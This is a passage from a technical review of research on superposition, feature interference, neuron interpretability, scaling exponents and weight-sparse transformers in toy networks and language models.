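Adversarial training adds attacked inputs to the training data. Gorton and Lewis trained storage networks on an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs and found that this reduced the number of features per dimension. In one comparison, features overlapped twice as much on average in the ordinary network as in the resistant one.

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, examined which features adversarial training removes. The main test multiplied the values of 30 features by 6 and those of the other 70 by 0.2. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsities tested. Ordinary training kept all 100 features at two of those sparsities.

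Elimadi interprets the weak features as non-robust, meaning useful on ordinary inputs but easy for an attacker to disrupt. But the weak features also mattered much less to the loss. The strong features were 30 times larger, so the same relative error on one of them added 900 times as much to the squared error. The attacks were also more than four times as large as the highest value a weak feature could have. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of fragility from the effect of unimportance.

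The result still fits the cost-benefit hypothesis. Attacks make harmful combinations of features common in the training data, so every extra feature does more damage through interference. A feature that is worth storing for ordinary inputs can then do more harm than good.

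## How far language models resemble the toy models

Toy networks show how interference can push out features and circuits, but not how much of a language model's loss comes from it. Measuring that directly would require a list of the model's features, which nobody has, so researchers rely on indirect evidence. The most quantitative evidence is how the loss changes as models get wider.

### Two ways for width to help

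Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, trained the storage model on up to 10,240 features, ranging from common to rare. They used weight decay to control superposition separately from the data. The networks represented about as many features as they had dimensions under strong weight decay, but nearly all the features under negative decay, which pulls every feature direction towards length 1.

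Width lowers the loss for a different reason in each case. When a network drops the rare features, its loss is proportional to their total frequency. Extra width lets it represent the most common of them. If the frequency of the i-th feature is proportional to i^(−α), with α above 1 and far more features than dimensions, the loss falls with width m as m^(−(α−1)). With α = 1.2, doubling the width lowers the loss by only 13%.

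When a network represents every feature, the loss comes from overlaps. The minimum total overlap, n(n − m)/m, is spread over n(n − 1) ordered pairs of features, so the average squared overlap is at least

(n − m)/(m(n − 1))

This is close to 1/m when n is much larger than m. Doubling the width then halves the loss, almost regardless of how common each feature is. In the trained networks, the exponent stayed near 1 until α reached about 1.5, and above that it followed 2(α − 1). Liu and colleagues observed this rule but could not derive it. At the same width, networks with strong superposition also had a lower loss than those with weak superposition.

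The two cases have different implications for retention. If models drop rare features, a wider model has features that a narrower one lacks, as in the linear networks of Huang and colleagues. If they represent every feature, the narrower model has the same features but reads them less accurately.

### An exponent of 0.91

Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), with about 100 million to 70 billion weights. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and took its direction from the output head, the matrix that converts the model's final activations into a score for every token. The average squared overlap between these directions was roughly 1/m. They also fitted the models' losses with

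L = C/m^a + L₀

where L₀ is the part of the loss that doesn't depend on model size, such as the unpredictability of the text itself. The fitted exponent a was 0.91 ± 0.04. For the Chinchilla models, which DeepMind trained to study how loss depends on size and data, they inferred an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06. With an exponent of 0.91, doubling the width removes about 47% of the loss that depends on size, compared with 50% in the toy model.

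The overlaps are weak evidence by themselves, because random directions also have an average squared overlap of 1/m.

The exponent is more informative, but interpreting it depends on treating tokens as features. Token frequencies have an α close to 1, so a model that dropped the rare tokens would improve very slowly with width. An exponent of 0.91 therefore fits strong superposition much better. But nobody knows how the frequencies of a model's internal features are distributed. If their α were 1.9, a model that dropped the rare features would also have an exponent of about 0.9.

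The output head may also be a special case. A language model has to score every token, and Liu and colleagues suggest that the loss function may favour a nonzero direction even for unimportant tokens, because negative overlaps with other tokens help keep their probabilities low. This may not apply to features in middle layers.

Depth is another complication, because wider models usually have more layers. The number of weights is roughly proportional to m² times the number of layers, and in the Chinchilla family it grows roughly as m^2.52, so a model twice as wide has about 1.4 times as many layers. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the loss must come from processing in those layers. They expect that part to shrink at a similar rate, but they didn't measure it. Their results make it plausible that overlap at the output limits language models, but provide little evidence about interference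 between the circuits that produce the output.

### Neurons with one main job

Those circuits run partly through neurons, which seem less mixed than many researchers had assumed. Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits that about 90% of neurons have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. These figures depend on how many weak activations the audit includes and what counts as one function. One tool reported unrelated functions for a neuron that responds to the Titanic because it examined only the preceding text and missed that the neuron often detected that "boat" came next.

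Cammarata's experiments with image networks bear more directly on interference. In InceptionV1, the network with the cat-and-car neuron, almost no neurons in the last layer were interpretable. Changing the architecture while keeping the size and training data the same made 99–100% of them interpretable. Cammarata then trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. In small versions, one neuron might represent many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for specific cars. Even the small versions didn't save space by using one neuron for unrelated things.

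This conflicts with the simplest account of superposition, in which a crowded network combines unrelated features because they rarely occur together. It conflicts less with the toy models, which merged correlated features into one direction when space was most limited. Merging similar features also loses the distinctions between them. For example, a circuit can't identify which kind of car is in a picture from a neuron that responds to all kinds.

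Cammarata also reinterprets an early example of superposition, in which a car feature seemed to spread across several dog neurons. Cammarata says that no later neurons read the car feature from this combination, although researchers had assumed that they did. If so, the example wouldn't count as superposition under Shi and colleagues' stricter definition, which requires a readout.

IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks the broader claim stretches the word "readable" too far.

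### One neuron in two facts

In Part 1, Shone and Dunlap measured how neurons affect the output, not just what activates them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) explains that a neuron in a transformer adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream. They translated each neuron's vector into the tokens it promotes, and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

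One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes "John" both when the text is about the password cracker John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron makes the same contribution to the output for inputs that look unrelated.

This neuron also shows that circuits can share a neuron that has only one function. Both facts depend on it, so an update that changes its output vector affects both. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and that those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. Sharing a neuron in this way need not cause interference, because both circuits need it to do the same thing. The toy circuits that doubled two different features with a single weight could share that weight for the same reason.

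Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a transformer's neurons describe its computation as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders do. If every circuit relied on a faint pattern across thousands of unrelated neurons, we would expect the description in neurons to be much less sparse.

### How many neurons a token needs

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a language model relies on weak activations. The test used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many groups of neurons. Setting the weakest 92.2% of each token's activations in the selected groups to zero raised the loss by 2.9%.

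They also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. Given only a description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When the researchers replaced a neuron's strong activations with ones simulated from its description, they undid 73% of the recoverable damage from switching it off. The descriptions worked best for strong activations, which also had the most influence on later layers.

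These results suggest that weak activations contribute little to average performance, but a 2.9% rise in loss isn't trivial. In the models that Mircea and colleagues studied, doubling the number of training steps late in training lowered the loss by less than that. A rare circuit could also depend on weak activations without affecting the average much. If a circuit matters on one input in 10,000, this test might not detect even its complete failure.

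In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. In all four families of dense models, which use every neuron for every token, larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total.

| Family | Model sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
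| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The 7.8% figure from Tigges and colleagues also excludes a group of neurons that processes every token, which they left untouched. When inneratom-ai included that group, the same rule kept about 18% of the model's active neurons. Ranking all the active neurons together reduced this to 12%.

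The number of neurons matters because cross-talk in the toy models depends on how many features are active relative to the width. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the number of neurons needed per token rises about 20-fold, while the width of the residual stream rises only about eightfold. Much of the increase comes from extra layers, and several neurons can represent one feature, so these counts don't give k directly. But nothing in them suggests that large models avoid interference by using very few neurons at a time.

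### Clean neurons in a crowded stream

The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons, and each adds its own fixed vector to a residual stream of 5,376 dimensions. Those vectors have to overlap, even if every neuron represents only one feature.

Whether the overlaps cause interference depends on what the vectors represent. If a hundred neurons promote the token "John", their vectors should overlap, and no later layer has to distinguish them. Counting neurons therefore doesn't show how many separate features share the stream.

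Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. This makes crowding more likely, because features from many layers have to fit into one space unless later layers erase the ones that are no longer needed. If meanings changed completely from layer to layer, each layer could use the same dimensions for a new set of features.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that well-trained models close to full capacity have something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. The argument is limited to these models because compression is unnecessary when a model has spare capacity. Linsefors, who has also worked on toy models of computation in superposition, expects that superposition everywhere would cause too much noise and that error correction probably wouldn't be worthwhile.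 The hand-built rotation network supports the point about noise, because circuits that shared its 1,000 neurons soon failed. The signs of error correction in language models are too small to settle whether it would be worthwhile.

Linsefors also points to a method that splits a model's weights into components. The method yielded fewer active components in the neuron layers than there were neurons, so each component could in principle have had its own neuron. This is evidence against heavy sharing of neurons, provided the method didn't miss rarely active components or merge several components into one.

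If this view is right, the toy models of storage resemble language models more closely than the toy models of computation do. Circuits would still compete, but more for room in the residual stream and for weights than for neurons. The counting limit on ordered lists of ANDs would still apply, since it depends on the information in the weights and not on whether each neuron performs one function or several.

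### Mixed neurons without a shortage

The few neurons that do mix unrelated features may not indicate a shortage of neurons either, since features can come to share a neuron by chance alone, as they did in Lecomte and colleagues' models.

For a rough estimate of how often this could happen, suppose there are 100 features and 1,000 neurons, each feature starts with its largest weight on a random neuron, and training concentrates the feature there. Each of the 4,950 pairs of features has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting on the same neuron, so about five pairs will share one. In about half of these pairs, the two weights have opposite signs. A ReLU can then remove the cross-talk whenever only one of the features is active, so if the two never occur together, no gradient separates them.

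With n features and m neurons, chance would produce about n²/(4m) lasting collisions, so doubling the number of neurons would halve the number of collisions. A wider layer would also ease a shortage of neurons, so finding fewer mixed neurons in wider layers doesn't identify the cause. A better test would be to start the features on separate neurons. If chance alone had combined them, they could stay separate without raising the loss, whereas a network with too few neurons couldn't keep them all separate without raising it.

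### Interference that different models share

Gong, Lai and colleagues found in *Signal in the Noise* that some interference in language models stays the same from one model to the next. This differs from Olah and colleagues' copying networks, where two training runs produced matching useful connections but unrelated interference weights.

*Signal in the Noise* used sparse autoencoders to find pairs of features that belonged to different clusters of meaning but interfered strongly in a model's activations. It then tested how pushing the activations along one feature's direction changed the next word. The prompts included incomplete sentences of about 20 tokens, written so that a word from a chosen category was very likely to come next. For example, a model completed a sentence about a brother trying a new recipe while being steered along a "Beethoven" direction.

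The interference patterns carried over between models with different architectures and training. Gong and colleagues also used them to manipulate models, by steering activations and by writing prompts. When they asked models about the interfering pairs, the models usually did not identify any association.

The results are compatible if the data determine much of the arrangement. All the features in the copying networks were interchangeable, so nothing favoured one arrangement over another. Features in text differ in frequency and in how often they occur together, and most language models learn from similar text. Stevinson and colleagues found the same contrast in toy classifiers, where separately trained networks arranged their features similarly only when the inputs were strongly correlated.

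Some of the shared connections may also be useful. If agreement between models is a sign of a real connection, the patterns Gong and colleagues found look real. Two features can seem unrelated to people even though the training data link them. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Without "diy", the other two would look like an arbitrary pair.

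Researchers could tell harmful interference from an obscure but useful association by removing the connection and measuring the loss on ordinary text, as the study of the one-layer transformer did. Until they do, the shared patterns are good evidence that overlap isn't purely random, but weaker evidence that it harms these models' performance.

### Forbidding most connections

Sparse training is a more direct experiment, because it changes how easily circuits can share. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero by keeping only the largest entries in every weight matrix after each update. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. The researchers also allowed only about one in four activations to be nonzero.

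In a model with few connections, a neuron can read from and write to only a few dimensions of the residual stream, so spreading a feature over many dimensions uses up scarce connections. If dense models approximate larger, sparser networks, as Elhage and colleagues suggested, a wide model with few connections should learn circuits that are easier to separate.

To measure this, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a single or double quotation mark should close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model that could still do it with everything else fixed at its average activation. The sparse model's circuits were about one sixteenth the size of those in a dense model with the same loss on ordinary code.

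The circuit for closing strings has nine connections. One neuron detects that a quotation mark opened the string, and another records which kind it was. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the kind of mark from the second. The four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so even this small circuit isn't completely separate from it.

At a fixed total size, allowing fewer nonzero weights made the circuits smaller but raised the model's overall loss. Gao and colleagues describe their sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and unlikely ever to match the best dense models. They also had difficulty keeping the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

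Widening a model without adding nonzero weights lowered the loss and shrank the circuits. We would expect this if a lack of room had been forcing circuits to overlap. But a wider model also has more possible positions for its nonzero weights, and their placement holds information. When one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, specifying the positions takes about 11 bits per nonzero weight, more than the value of an 8-bit weight contains. The improvement could therefore come from less interference, from the extra information, or from both.

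The lost capability is just as hard to interpret. Sparse models may lose capability because they have to use separate connections for circuits that dense models could combine, but they also have fewer adjustable weights and are harder to train. The overall loss doesn't show which abilities disappeared. A test of the cost-benefit hypothesis would need to measure common and rare circuits separately as the number of connections falls.

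### Small circuits that may be misleading

Jacob Drori has objected that the circuits found in weight-sparse models can be easy to interpret yet unfaithful, meaning they don't show how the full model does the task. The search is for a small set of parts that gives the right answer when everything else is held fixed, and it can succeed by removing important parts whose effects happen to cancel.

Suppose five parts of a model contribute 4, −2, −1, 1 and −1 to an output, for a total of 1. If the search keeps only the fourth part and sets the others to zero, the output is still 1. The resulting circuit is small and accurate, but it leaves out most of the computation.

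Gao and colleagues checked that their circuits were necessary as well as sufficient. When they removed a circuit and left the rest of the model intact, performance on the task fell sharply. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because the misleading circuit in the example would also pass the check: removing the fourth part changes the output from 1 to 0.

Their prediction about nested lists is stronger evidence. One circuit appeared to measure how deeply a list was nested by averaging a signal from opening brackets over all the preceding text. If so, a longer list should dilute the signal and cause mistakes. The full, unpruned model did fail on longer lists. This supports the explanation of that circuit, though not necessarily of the others.

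Researchers who split models' weights into components have run into similar cancellations and propose a stricter test. After someone chooses which parts to keep, an adversary chooses which of the remaining parts to remove to maximize the loss. In the example, the adversary could remove the three negative contributions and leave the 4, which would raise the output to 5 and show that the circuit is incomplete. The adversary needs limits, such as having to make the same choice for a whole batch of inputs, because otherwise it could break a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise.

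The same problem could affect some of the work on neurons, although nobody has confirmed that it does. The test by Tigges and colleagues seems less vulnerable to it, because they chose neurons by activation strength instead of searching for the combination with the lowest loss. Drori's objection doesn't affect the measurements of how much sparsity raised the loss, since Gao and colleagues calculated overall loss from complete models. But it does cast doubt on how far sparsity separated the circuits.
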